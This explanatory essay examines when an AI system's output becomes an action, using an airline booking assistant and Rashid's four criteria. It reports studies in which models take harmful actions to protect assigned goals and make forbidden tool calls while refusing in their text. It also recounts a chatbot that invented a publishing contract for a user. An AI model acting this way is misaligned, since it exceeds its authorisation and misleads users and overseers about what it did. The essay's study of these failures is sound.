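# When an AI system's output counts as an act: four criteria for telling advice from action

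## What AI systems put out, and four criteria for sorting it

An AI system gives advice when it informs or recommends and leaves the decision to the reader, and it acts when its output directly changes something in the world, such as by moving money or deleting a file. For years most AI systems only advised. They ranked options or summarised documents, and a person took any action that followed. Current language models do both, often within one conversation, with little on the screen to show when they switch.

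In *From Recommender to Actor*, published in *Minds and Machines*, Rashid (2026) proposed four criteria for finding the point where advice turns into action: causal efficacy, autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience. Rashid is an assistant professor of computer science at Illinois State University. The criteria apply to anything a model outputs, whether a paragraph for a reader or a command for another program. Calling an output an act does not imply that the system is conscious or meant anything by it. Rashid also rejects that implication in *When the Machine Starts to Act*, a post about how the paper came to be written.

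An airline's booking assistant can produce outputs that range from advice to action. If a passenger writes that she may not be able to fly on Friday, the assistant could tell her that her fare allows cancellation, prepare the cancellation so that she only has to send it, or cancel the booking itself. The three replies may look much alike on her phone, but only the third gives up her seat.

### From text to tool call

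A language model on its own produces only text. For it to cancel a booking, a developer has to connect it to other software. The developer's application sends the model the passenger's message and a list of tools, each a named operation with a description and the details it needs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the examples of checking the weather, reading a customer's account and issuing a refund for a lost order. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a short structured message containing the tool's name and the required details. For the airline, that might be "cancel_reservation" and a booking number.

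OpenAI divides tool calling into five steps. The application sends the request and the list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the matching code, then sends the result back to the model. Finally, the model returns either a reply for the person or another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats.

The booking disappears at the third step, in which the model takes no part. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Even so, it makes more sense to judge the model together with the software around it than to treat its output as advice. The model only proposes the cancellation, but a program that runs every request it receives does not evaluate the proposal, and the passenger has lost her seat whether we call the output advice or action.

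Engineers call that software the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the system that determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the run may stop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, which keeps the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing going without human guidance. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single agreed definition of the term, and some writers reserve the word "scaffold" for the parts that developers assemble before a run begins. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness working together.

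Whether the model's output is a draft or a cancellation can depend entirely on the harness. Suppose the model emits the call to cancel, with the passenger's booking number in it. One harness runs the call at once. Another shows her the details and runs it only if she presses a button. The output is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which it is by reading it. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes both a component that handles calls automatically and manual handling for developers who want control over execution. Developers can't hold calls to some tools this way. Anthropic runs web searches and sandboxed code on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the developer's application receives the response.

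A developer can also put the pause into the model's instructions. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers, includes an airline assistant with this instruction, and its successor *τ²-Bench* (2025) keeps it. The assistant may book, modify or cancel flights, but before any action that updates the booking database, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes". The policy's list of such actions omits cancelling, though a cancellation also updates the database. Each turn must be either a message to the customer or a tool call, never both, which makes the transcripts easy to sort. Unlike a harness that withholds the call whatever the model emits, a written rule like this works only as far as the model follows it.

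An output's format doesn't determine whether it is advice or an act. Some tool calls only read information, such as a weather forecast or a booking, without changing it. Plain text, meanwhile, can trigger software. Anthropic tells developers who write pattern-matching code to extract a decision from a model's prose that the decision should have been a tool call, which implies that some developers do this. Text can also report an act that never took place. An agent may end a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database.

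The form of an output seems to affect what a model chooses. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) put models in situations where a harmful action would preserve the goal in their instructions. Models chose the harmful action 47.8% of the time when they described their next action in a sentence, and 73.8% of the time when they had to issue it as a single call from a list of five tools. Some of that gap may arise because a list of five tools leaves less room for hedging than a sentence does. More realistic conditions also didn't always make the results worse. One of the two factors in the harmful-action rate, which the study calls harmful resolution, fell from 45.3% when the prompt stated both the facts and the harmful option to 2.8% when the model had to retrieve the facts and work out the option unaided. Even so, asking an assistant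 what it would do about a booking seems a poor way to learn what it will do when the cancellation tool is available.

### From fetching documents to carrying out tasks

The systems that concern Rashid began as a way of answering questions better. A language model's knowledge stops at its training, so on its own it can only guess at this month's fare rules. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, uses the passenger's question to search a collection of documents, here the airline's rules, and passes the best-matching extracts to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from those extracts. *SoK*, a survey of these systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), describes the classic design as a fixed sequence of retrieving once and then generating. If the search returns the rules for the wrong fare class, the model cannot search again.

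Researchers gradually loosened that sequence. Early versions let the system search repeatedly, but on crude triggers, such as reaching a set number of words or word fragments. ReAct, a prompting method, had the model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as search queries. Toolformer taught a model which tools to call and when. WebGPT searched and browsed for evidence before answering. In what Mishra and colleagues call agentic RAG, retrieval is one of several tools. At each step, the model chooses whether to retrieve, reason further, call another tool, or stop, based on what it has gathered so far.

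Their scheme puts all other tool use into a single class, so checking a booking and cancelling it count as the same kind of step. That is reasonable if the aim is to study how a system reaches a good answer. But the two steps are very different for the passenger, and the loop that fetched her fare rules can now go straight on to cancel her flight. Rashid argues that tool calling strains existing frameworks for accountability and human oversight because it can combine retrieval, reasoning and action in one pipeline. He says those frameworks need a way to identify when an output is no longer merely informational and becomes an "executable intervention in the world".

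### Rashid's four questions

The paper grew out of an experiment at home. Rashid says he installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) and gave it nearly full access. It built a spreadsheet and an interactive website. Some months later he set up a second agent, OpenClaw, which diagnosed driver faults, adjusted system settings and searched for cheap flights to Bangladesh, where his parents live. He found none of these tasks frightening on its own, and thought their convenience was what deserved attention. The tasks also differed in kind, because a traveller still has to decide what to do with a list of cheap flights, while a changed system setting has already taken effect.

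Rashid calls the two sides of the line "epistemic advice" and "performative action". "Performative" already has two other established meanings. The philosopher J. L. Austin used it for utterances that do what they describe, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. In machine learning, performative prediction concerns forecasts that change what they forecast, as when a traffic warning leads drivers to avoid the road. Rashid's sense is narrower than either in one respect, because the output has to intervene in the world. A cancellation call is performative in his sense even though nobody says anything to anyone, while a gloomy forecast that people merely read is not obviously performative.

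He attaches a plain question to each criterion. These are yes-or-no questions, but most real cases are matters of degree, so the last column rephrases the questions to ask how much. That column is a reconstruction, not his wording.

| Criterion | Plain question | As a matter of degree (reconstruction) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal efficacy | Can the system really change anything outside itself? | How far the output changes something outside the system |
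| Autonomy | Does it pick the means, or only follow a precise instruction? | How far the system, and not a person, chooses the means and carries them out |
| Irreversibility | Would the results be hard to undo? | How far the effect is beyond undoing by those entitled to undo it |
| Moral salience | Does it matter for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust? | How much the effect matters for any of these |

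Rashid writes that where the answers are yes, the system is no longer a simple assistant, and people are dealing with "delegated executable authority". On a natural reading, the phrase means that somebody has handed over a power to alter things that matter to others, and that software can exercise this power without further help.

The airline assistant, which is not one of his examples, shows how the four criteria can give different answers. Telling the passenger that her fare allows cancellation changes nothing outside the conversation unless she acts on it. Cancelling the booking does change something, and this matters to her because she loses the trip and perhaps the fare. Whether the assistant chose the means depends on her request. If she typed "cancel my Friday flight", it followed a precise instruction. If she typed "sort out my Friday" and it settled on cancelling, it chose the means.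 Whether anyone can undo the cancellation depends on the airline's rules and on whether the seat has gone to someone else. So even the clearest act of the three may not clearly meet all four criteria.

Rashid says it matters where the line between advice and action falls because executable outputs can fragment responsibility, weaken oversight and lead people to trust a system more or less than it deserves. His post lists who might have to answer when an agent deletes the wrong record or approves the wrong transaction: the user, the developer, the organisation, the model's provider, whoever connected the tool and whoever failed to review the log. With advice, the list is shorter in practice because one person visibly made the decision.

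There is some evidence that tracing an act to its sources is hard even with a full transcript. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) work through a flight cancellation much like the passenger's. The decision to call the cancellation tool came from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number came from the customer's original request. The act therefore had several sources, and which of them matters depends on what an auditor wants to know. On a benchmark of 1,396 such auditing questions, their own system identified the right source 64.5% of the time, and the strongest frontier model they compared it with did so 60.4% of the time. The benchmark covers only the visible conversation history, not the model's internal workings, so it probably understates how hard it is to explain why an agent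 did what it did.

On oversight, Rashid worries more about habit than about error. People used to have time between knowing and doing to hesitate, or to notice that a possible action was unwise or illegal. Tool calling can remove that time. He writes that he was not afraid of AI turning evil, but "afraid that humans would become passive." He supports this with personal experience and argument, not measurement. A confirmation button may not solve the problem, since people can press it without reading. He proposes three design measures, which he calls traceability, reversibility and normative containment.

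United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights on travellers' behalf, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). The ban left travellers wondering what they could still use AI for, and Stoltz (2026) responded in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* with advice on using AI to find cheaper fares.

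## Causal efficacy: does the output itself change anything?

People can disagree about how to apply Rashid's first criterion, even though it looks like the easiest of the four. Sending the airline's cancellation command alters a record, while explaining the fare rules doesn't. But two people reading the same log can disagree about whether the assistant changed anything, because they count different things as the output or draw the system's boundary in different places.

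### Choosing what to judge

Suppose the assistant looks up the passenger's booking, tells her that her fare allows cancellation, receives her "yes" and sends the cancellation call. A reviewer could judge the sentence about her fare, the call, the whole conversation, or the assistant and the passenger as one system. A reviewer who judges the whole conversation will see that it ended with a lost seat, and may class everything in it as an act, including the harmless lookup. If the reviewer treats the passenger as part of the system, her "yes" becomes an internal step and the assistant has no separate person to advise.

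Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that observers can't avoid making choices like these. On the standard definition they start from, a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a commitment the observer has to supply, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

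The first two conditions matter most here. Where the boundary lies can depend on the situation. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Boundaries in software can vary too. If a learning program uses a neural network to process what it observes, the boundary can go around the whole network or only its last few layers, and quantities such as the program's best strategy can change with the choice.

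The second condition, that a system is the source of its own behaviour, is easy to apply in simple cases. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Harder cases can depend on how the system is modelled. Researchers who developed a formal method for finding agents in causal models noted that its results depend on which variables the modeller includes. Abel and colleagues conclude that one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none.

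In the case of the cancelled flight, a company that sells models has an obvious interest in drawing the system's boundary around the model alone, because it can then say that other software cancelled the flight. An airline that assembled the harness might also prefer that boundary if it can then blame the cancellation on the model's output.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which may be too strong for practical purposes. Their argument is philosophical and has no formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. One option they discuss, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to adopt whatever description is most useful. A reviewer separating advice from action needs the frame for a fairly specific purpose, to find out whether a person still makes a decision after the output and before the change. The boundary should therefore enclose the model and its harness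 and leave every person outside. Within it, the natural unit is one output together with whatever the harness does with it. A reviewer should fix the boundary and the unit before opening the log. Judging whole sessions is still a useful second check, because a developer or a model can split one large act into steps that each look small.

Some philosophers of action hold that a single action can have several descriptions. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man pumping poisoned water into a house's tank. He moves his arm, operates the pump, fills the tank and poisons the people in the house. On her view, these are four descriptions of one action. In Donald Davidson's 1963 example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler, and Davidson also counts this as one action. Other philosophers, notably Alvin Goldman, have counted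 these as several acts, but the single-act view seems more useful for reading logs.

On that view, "the model produced a string of characters" and "the assistant cancelled the flight" can both be true descriptions of one event if the boundary includes the harness, so the first does not refute the second. Anscombe and Davidson also required that the person intend the action under at least one of its descriptions, a condition missing from Rashid's criteria.

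### What would differ without the output

Once the unit is fixed, the test is counterfactual. If this one output were removed, and the passenger's request, the harness, the tools and the state of the booking stayed as they were, what would be different outside the system? If nothing would, the output had no causal efficacy.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation makes the question more precise. P(y|x) is the probability of y among cases where someone observes x, while P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y when someone intervenes to make x happen. The two can differ greatly. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* illustrates this with church records from Murcia, Spain, covering 1600 to 1836. The chance of rain on any given day was 71% higher if the local church had held prayers for rain within the past month. The economists who studied the records attribute this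 to droughts rather than to prayer, because droughts led people to pray and, in that region, a long dry spell also made rain more likely to follow. Observing a prayer was therefore good evidence of rain, but praying to bring rain wouldn't work.

Correlations can mislead in the same way when the output is an assistant's message. Suppose 60% of passengers who ask about cancelling and are told that their fare allows it go on to cancel, compared with 5% of all passengers. The message doesn't account for the whole 55-point difference, because people who ask about cancelling are usually already thinking of doing so. Now suppose the airline withholds the message at random from half of those who ask, and 55% of that half cancel anyway. Then P(cancel|do(message)) is 0.60 and P(cancel|do(no message)) is 0.55, so the message raises the cancellation rate by five percentage points. This effect is mediated,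 because each extra cancellation went through a passenger's own decision.

The comparison comes out very differently for the tool call. If the harness runs every call at once and the server fails one time in a hundred, the probability that the booking is gone a minute later is 0.99 with the call. Without the call, it might be 0.01, because a few passengers cancel by another route in that minute. The difference is 98 percentage points, with no human decision between the call and the cancellation. If the harness adds a confirmation button, the 0.99 drops to roughly the share of passengers who press it, so the reviewer has to state which harness the figure assumes.

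Tiehen then argues, following Pearl, that language models cannot learn causal relations from their training data, and notes that other researchers are more optimistic. The test doesn't depend on who is right, because a system can have an effect without understanding it, as a thermostat does when it warms a room. The reviewer has to do the causal reasoning.

The plain counterfactual test gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose the passenger never paid, and the airline's own software would have released her seat at midnight. Without the assistant's call at four in the afternoon, the seat would still have been gone by morning, but it would be odd to conclude that the call did nothing. The usual repair is to describe the outcome more finely, including when and how it happened. The seat was gone at five o'clock because of the call. Two agents that send the same cancellation at the same moment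 pose a harder problem, since removing either call alone changes nothing. The reviewer then has to remove both calls together and judge them as a pair.

A literal reading of the criterion also risks including every output, because every output changes something outside the system, if only by lighting up pixels, using electricity and adding a line to a log. The criterion therefore needs a minimum threshold. A workable one, which is not in Rashid's account, is to count a change only if it outlasts the conversation and someone outside the system could rely on it or encounter it. An altered booking meets this threshold, and so does an altered seat preference, although hardly anyone will care about it. How much a change matters is a question for moral salience, and considering it here as well would count it twice.

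A call can appear to succeed without changing anything. If the booking was already cancelled, a second cancellation call can return a confirmation and leave the database unchanged. The reviewer therefore has to compare the booking before and after the call.

### How far a system can reach

The question so far has been about single outputs, but someone deciding whether to deploy an assistant has no outputs to examine yet and needs to know how much the system could change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) offer a scale for this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They describe AI agents along four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality), and their efficacy dimension is close to Rashid's causal efficacy. They also draw the same boundary, separating a financial adviser that can only recommend trades from one that carries out transactions worth millions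 of dollars.

On their account, efficacy depends on how much control the system has within its environment and on what kind of environment that is. They distinguish four levels of control:

- **Observation only.** The system cannot change its environment at all.
- **Minor, or constrained.** It has few actions, or weak ones, and the effects are usually local and temporary.
- **Intermediate.** It can bring about substantial changes that last and that spread across several parts of the environment.
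- **Comprehensive.** It can reshape the environment in many respects and comes close to controlling it.

A simulated environment has strict limits, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its outputs and decide what to do. In a physical environment, the system handles material things directly, and nobody can simply restore the earlier state. Combining control and environment gives a score from E.0 to E.5.

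| Environment | Observation only | Constrained | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Outside the observation-only column, each step up in control adds one point to the score, and so does each step from simulated to mediated to physical. This makes the matrix easy to use, but the same score can describe very different systems. A system scored E.3 might be a program with complete control of a simulation or a robot with a few weak actions in a real room. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough guides for use in advance and say that the weights may need adjusting.

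They rate four systems. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets E.1 because it works only within a simulated game whose rules it cannot alter. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets E.2 because it can influence what people think and decide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets E.3, and a Waymo self-driving car gets E.4. ChatGPT-3.5 could only produce text for a reader, so all its output was advice in Rashid's sense, yet it scored higher than AlphaGo. No particular E-score marks the point where advice becomes action.

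The airline assistant is hard to classify. Its live booking database isn't a simulation, because resetting it would affect travellers. If the harness runs calls immediately, no person mediates the changes. But a booking record isn't a tangible object either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel face the same problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they describe as working mainly through people but able to affect the world more directly by calling other software. The physical row is probably the better fit for a live database, because its two distinguishing features are lasting changes and the absence of a human intermediary, and both apply here. An assistant that can alter only one customer's bookings would then score E.3.

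Anyone who uses the matrix's E-score for causal efficacy and then answers the rest of Rashid's four questions will also count some facts twice. The three environments differ partly in whether people can reverse the effects and how much the environment matters to human life, and Rashid asks about those separately, under irreversibility and moral salience. For causal efficacy, his first criterion, it is safer to use only the level of control and to record whether a person mediates the effect.

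### Measuring control in bits

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention a way to put a number on control. Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, captures how far an agent's actions can influence what it will later sense. The formula is

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the state that follows, and p(a) is the probability that the system picks each action. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the average number of bits one learns about the action by seeing only the resulting state. It equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), the uncertainty about the resulting state minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action. Taking the maximum over p(a) credits the system with the mix of actions that would show the most control, whether or not it ever acts that way.

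If every action has one certain result, nothing remains uncertain once the action is known, and the second term is zero. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. Take S′ to be the state of the passenger's booking:

- **A read-only assistant.** Whatever it looks up, the booking stays the same. There is one possible result, and log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
- **Four actions with four distinct results.** The assistant can leave the booking alone, cancel it, move it to Saturday or upgrade the seat. Picking each action a quarter of the time gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
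- **Four actions with three distinct results.** The upgrade tool is broken and leaves the booking as it was. Picking each action a quarter of the time now gives only 1.5 bits, because half the picks end in an unchanged booking. The best mix makes each of the three results equally likely, by giving the two ineffective actions a sixth each and the others a third each. That yields log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

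Unreliable tools lower the figure further. An assistant that can either cancel a booking or do nothing has 1 bit if cancelling always works. If cancelling works only half the time, the figure falls to about 0.32 bits, the maximum for any mix of the two actions, because an unchanged booking could mean either that the assistant did nothing or that its attempt failed.

Whether the read-only assistant has zero empowerment depends on the choice of S′. Klyubin defines empowerment in terms of the agent's own later inputs, and an assistant that picks which document to open controls what it reads next. Under that definition, it would have some empowerment even if it altered no records. Measuring change outside the system requires an S′ outside it.

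Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat empowerment as a value between 0 and 1, with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67 between constrained, intermediate and comprehensive control. Converting bits to this scale requires dividing by a maximum, and the choice of maximum can change the category. The assistant with the broken upgrade tool has four commands, which could deliver at most 2 bits. Dividing by 2 gives a score of 0.79, which is comprehensive control. If the booking could in principle take a thousand different states, the maximum is about 10 bits and the score is 0.16, which is constrained control.

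The number of bits also doesn't depend on what the results are. A switch that turns a desk lamp on or off has 1 bit of empowerment, and so does a switch that cuts power to a hospital. Most importantly, empowerment measures what a system could do, not what any one output did. An assistant with 2 bits may spend the whole day explaining fare rules. A deployment review can use empowerment as one measure of reach, but reviewers still need the counterfactual question to judge a particular output.

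### Reading, writing and reading that acts

Web engineers distinguished retrieving information from changing it long before language models had tools. Under HTTP, the protocol that browsers and apps use to talk to servers, each request names a method, such as GET to fetch a page, POST to submit something or DELETE to remove it. An early version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.1.1 Safe Methods*, specified that GET and the related HEAD method should never do anything other than retrieve. It called these methods "safe" so that browsers could present the others differently and make users aware that they were requesting a possibly unsafe action. The airline's confirmation step does something similar.

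The current standard, RFC 9110, keeps the idea and defines safe methods as essentially read-only, partly so that automated programs, such as search engine crawlers, can follow links without doing damage. The standard requires site owners who put commands like "delete" into web addresses to disable those commands for safe requests.

A safe request can still change things, though. The early standard acknowledged that nobody can guarantee a server won't do something extra when it receives a GET, but held that users cannot be accountable for side effects they didn't request. Rose (2017), in a message to a web standards mailing list, quoted similar wording from a later version and suggested that the judgement falls to the client because the client can't know what the server is really doing. "Safe" in HTTP therefore describes what the sender asked for, while causal efficacy concerns what happened.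 If a badly built site deletes a page whenever someone opens a certain link, an assistant that opens the link causes the deletion even though its request was safe.

A request that changes nothing can also be labelled as if it might. A search with many filters may not fit into a web address, so developers have often sent such searches by POST, a method that the standard does not class as safe. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the protocol, addressed this in *RFC 10008 on The HTTP QUERY Method* (2026). The new method, QUERY, lets a program send a long, structured query and still mark the request as safe. According to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026), QUERY is the first new standard HTTP method since 2010.

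InfoQ lists as a drawback of GET that filters placed in a web address leak into access logs. Reading can be an act mainly because a system has to send its question somewhere. Suppose the passenger tells the assistant that she is cancelling because she is starting chemotherapy, and the assistant searches the web for refund rules using her name and diagnosis. The assistant has overwritten nothing, but the search company now holds a fact about her health that it wouldn't otherwise have, perhaps in a log that it keeps for months. The counterfactual question has a clear answer, as long as changes in who knows what are counted. The figure of zero bits for a read-only assistant likewise assumed that S′ covered only the booking.

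An assistant can also bring information into a conversation where it doesn't belong. If it opens another passenger's record and shows it to whoever is asking, a stranger has read someone's travel plans even though the database is unchanged. A developer's read-only label on a tool doesn't rule out either kind of disclosure.

### Refusing in words while making the call

The text and the tool call can have very different effects, so it matters whether they agree. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested this in February 2026 on six models that were then at or near the frontier, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model worked as an assistant in one of six regulated fields, such as finance or law, with four or five mock tools and some planted private data. Most of the requests sought data the model should not have retrieved, and the rest were legitimate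 controls. Fixed rules, not an AI judge, determined whether a model had attempted a forbidden call. The experiment produced 17,420 usable results.

In a "GAP" case, the model made a forbidden call, but its final text refused the request and revealed none of the planted private data. When the models were instructed to check authorisation first and explain any refusal, 219 such cases remained, spread across all six models, or roughly 5% of the harmful requests under those instructions. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of these cases and two in the other 52.

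The rates depended heavily on the model and its instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. With the safety instructions, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. Claude's low rates partly reflect how rarely it used tools. Under neutral instructions, it made no calls in 74% of cases, and in cases with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

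The meaning of the 219 cases depends on the earlier point about reading. The researchers scored the text only after the calls had finished, so some models may have fetched the data, read it and then declined to pass it on. A reader of the conversation would see a proper refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but argue that the call itself is the violation, because in a real deployment the query reaches the data source as soon as it runs. That seems right for a confidential medical record but much less obvious for a public web page. None of these calls affected anyone in the experiment because the tools were mock-ups.

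The study also separates attempts from effects. In some runs, software blocked the forbidden calls before they executed. The models kept attempting them at about the same rate, though the test could have missed a change smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points. Under neutral instructions, the share of cases in which private data appeared in the text fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. Counting attempts is the better way to measure what a model tends to do, but under the causal efficacy criterion, a blocked call that changed nothing is a failed attempt.

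Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three. Each set presented the same underlying request as ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools and added pressure. For the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, they counted how often the same model made an unsafe tool call when it had tools. They tested five open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

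| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call despite chat refusal, ordinary tool use | Same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's gap was more than twice Llama's. Command-R's figure was low partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests with ordinary tool use. Every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety instructions narrowed the gap for every model. Gemma's fell from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's was still 39%.

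The two studies measure different things, so their percentages aren't comparable. In *Mind the GAP*, the refusal and the call occur in the same run. Gupta and colleagues compare separate runs, and their tool prompts name particular tools, while their chat prompts don't. Some of the difference between their runs may come from that wording and not from the tools being available. Gupta and colleagues scored the calls without executing them, so their study too measures attempts.

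One possible cause of the unsafe calls is a change in a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had associated with refusing in chat. This signal was weaker when tools were available in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 90% of the unsafe calls in Gemma, but almost entirely by stopping the model from calling any tool. In the other four models, it prevented only 13% to 34%. The signal seems to have more effect on whether a model acts at all than on whether its actions are safe.

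Counting only tool calls would also be a mistake. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages, then scored their answers whether or not they had used it. Mistral-7B used the tool on 7.8% of harmful requests, so a reviewer who checked only the harm that followed a call would have ranked it safest of the seven. Yet its answers were harmful 67.2% of the time, mostly because it relied on information from its training. Since the tool could only read pages, Nawal and colleagues assigned no harm to the call itself, a choice that Cartagena and Teixeira would presumably dispute.

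Across the seven models, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal. The text and the calls were still partly linked. When Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, without tools, the models that kept using the tool for legitimate requests also made unsafe calls less often, though they still made some.

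## Effects that pass through a person's decision

An obvious objection to the causal test is that a model can do harm without calling any tool, because people act on what they read. If the airline's assistant advises a passenger to cancel and she does, the result is the same as if the assistant had cancelled her seat itself. It is then unclear why the tool call should count as changing the world if the advice doesn't.

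J. L. Austin's work on language makes the objection harder to dismiss, because he gave up his own distinction between performative utterances and statements of fact. As Ortmann recounts in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, Austin came to see that even saying "the door is open" does something, such as informing or reminding a listener. He then described three kinds of act. A locutionary act is uttering meaningful words. An illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as betting, warning or advising, and it depends on shared conventions. A perlocutionary act is causing a further effect by speaking, such as alarm or a cancelled flight. On this account advising is an act, so nobody can defend Rashid's line by claiming that advice does nothing.

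But no convention makes advice to cancel count as a cancellation. The passenger can understand the advice and still keep her booking. Anyone who defends the causal test has to explain why her decision matters so much, and criminal courts have long faced a version of this problem.

### When a choice breaks the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. They meant an intervention by someone who intends to exploit the situation the first person created and isn't acting in concert with that person. Lawyers call such an intervention a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act.

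The House of Lords endorsed the principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*, one of the cases that *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) examines. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the injection, because the man had made a voluntary and informed decision. By the same reasoning, if a passenger reads an accurate account of her fare and then cancels her flight, the cancellation is her own act.

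The principle settles who is responsible, and it is compatible with one person influencing another. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who defended it in 1989, accepted that researchers can study human behaviour as the result of causes, and said that his doctrine was not "a scientific theory about the universe". The reply to the objection is therefore that the assistant's advice may well have affected the booking, but the passenger is responsible for the change if she chose freely and knew what she was doing.

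Deception, pressure and ignorance can each defeat that reply. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré noted that people naturally speak of coercion and deceit as causing what the victim does, but not of advice or encouragement, which are at most analogous to causes. *Field*, an English murder case, shows how little deception a court may require. The defendant, who stood to inherit from the victim, encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, intending it to kill him. The victim knew what he was drinking. The trial judge told the jury that giving him the whisky could still be a cause of his death unless he knew the defendant meant it to kill him, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction.

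The court compared the victim to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* criticises the comparison because the false promise makes the swim more dangerous, whereas a companion's hidden purpose doesn't make whisky any stronger. For AI advice, the court's broader view still seems more useful. Suppose the airline has told its assistant to steer passengers towards whatever costs the airline least. Everything the assistant says about the fare may be true, but a passenger who knew of the instruction would weigh the recommendation differently.

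Ignorance can arise without anyone intending to deceive. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong who spent months discussing his poems with a chatbot. The chatbot claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a real address in his town to meet an agent. He prepared carefully, but the meeting never took place because the chatbot had made up both the contract and the appointment. His choice was free and deliberate, but it wasn't informed, so on Hart and Honoré's formula it doesn't break the causal chain.

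The formula fits the decided cases less neatly than its defenders suggest. The man who died in *Kennedy (No 2)* was an addict, and many philosophers would say addicts are a textbook example of people who do not act freely. If a police officer shoots at a suspect and kills the hostage in front of him, courts can hold the suspect responsible for the death even though the officer acted deliberately. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a former lover, who later obtained euthanasia in Belgium after a careful assessment. The Court of Appeal held that his considered request did not automatically break the chain of causation. It sent the murder charge to the jury, which had to consider whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury did not convict her of murder.

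Companies that give advice through AI systems can often foresee its effects better than most human advisers can, which makes it harder for them to disclaim responsibility for those effects. An airline can count how many passengers cancel after its assistant recommends cancelling, whereas a friend giving the same advice can only guess whether anyone will take it.

Even when the chain is intact, it may be impossible to tell whether a person would have decided otherwise without a particular piece of advice, because, as Honoré pointed out, people usually decide for several reasons. Some theorists, including Hart and Honoré, therefore ask whether the advice was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the decision. Critics reply that this test requires reliable generalisations about how people decide, and that few exist.

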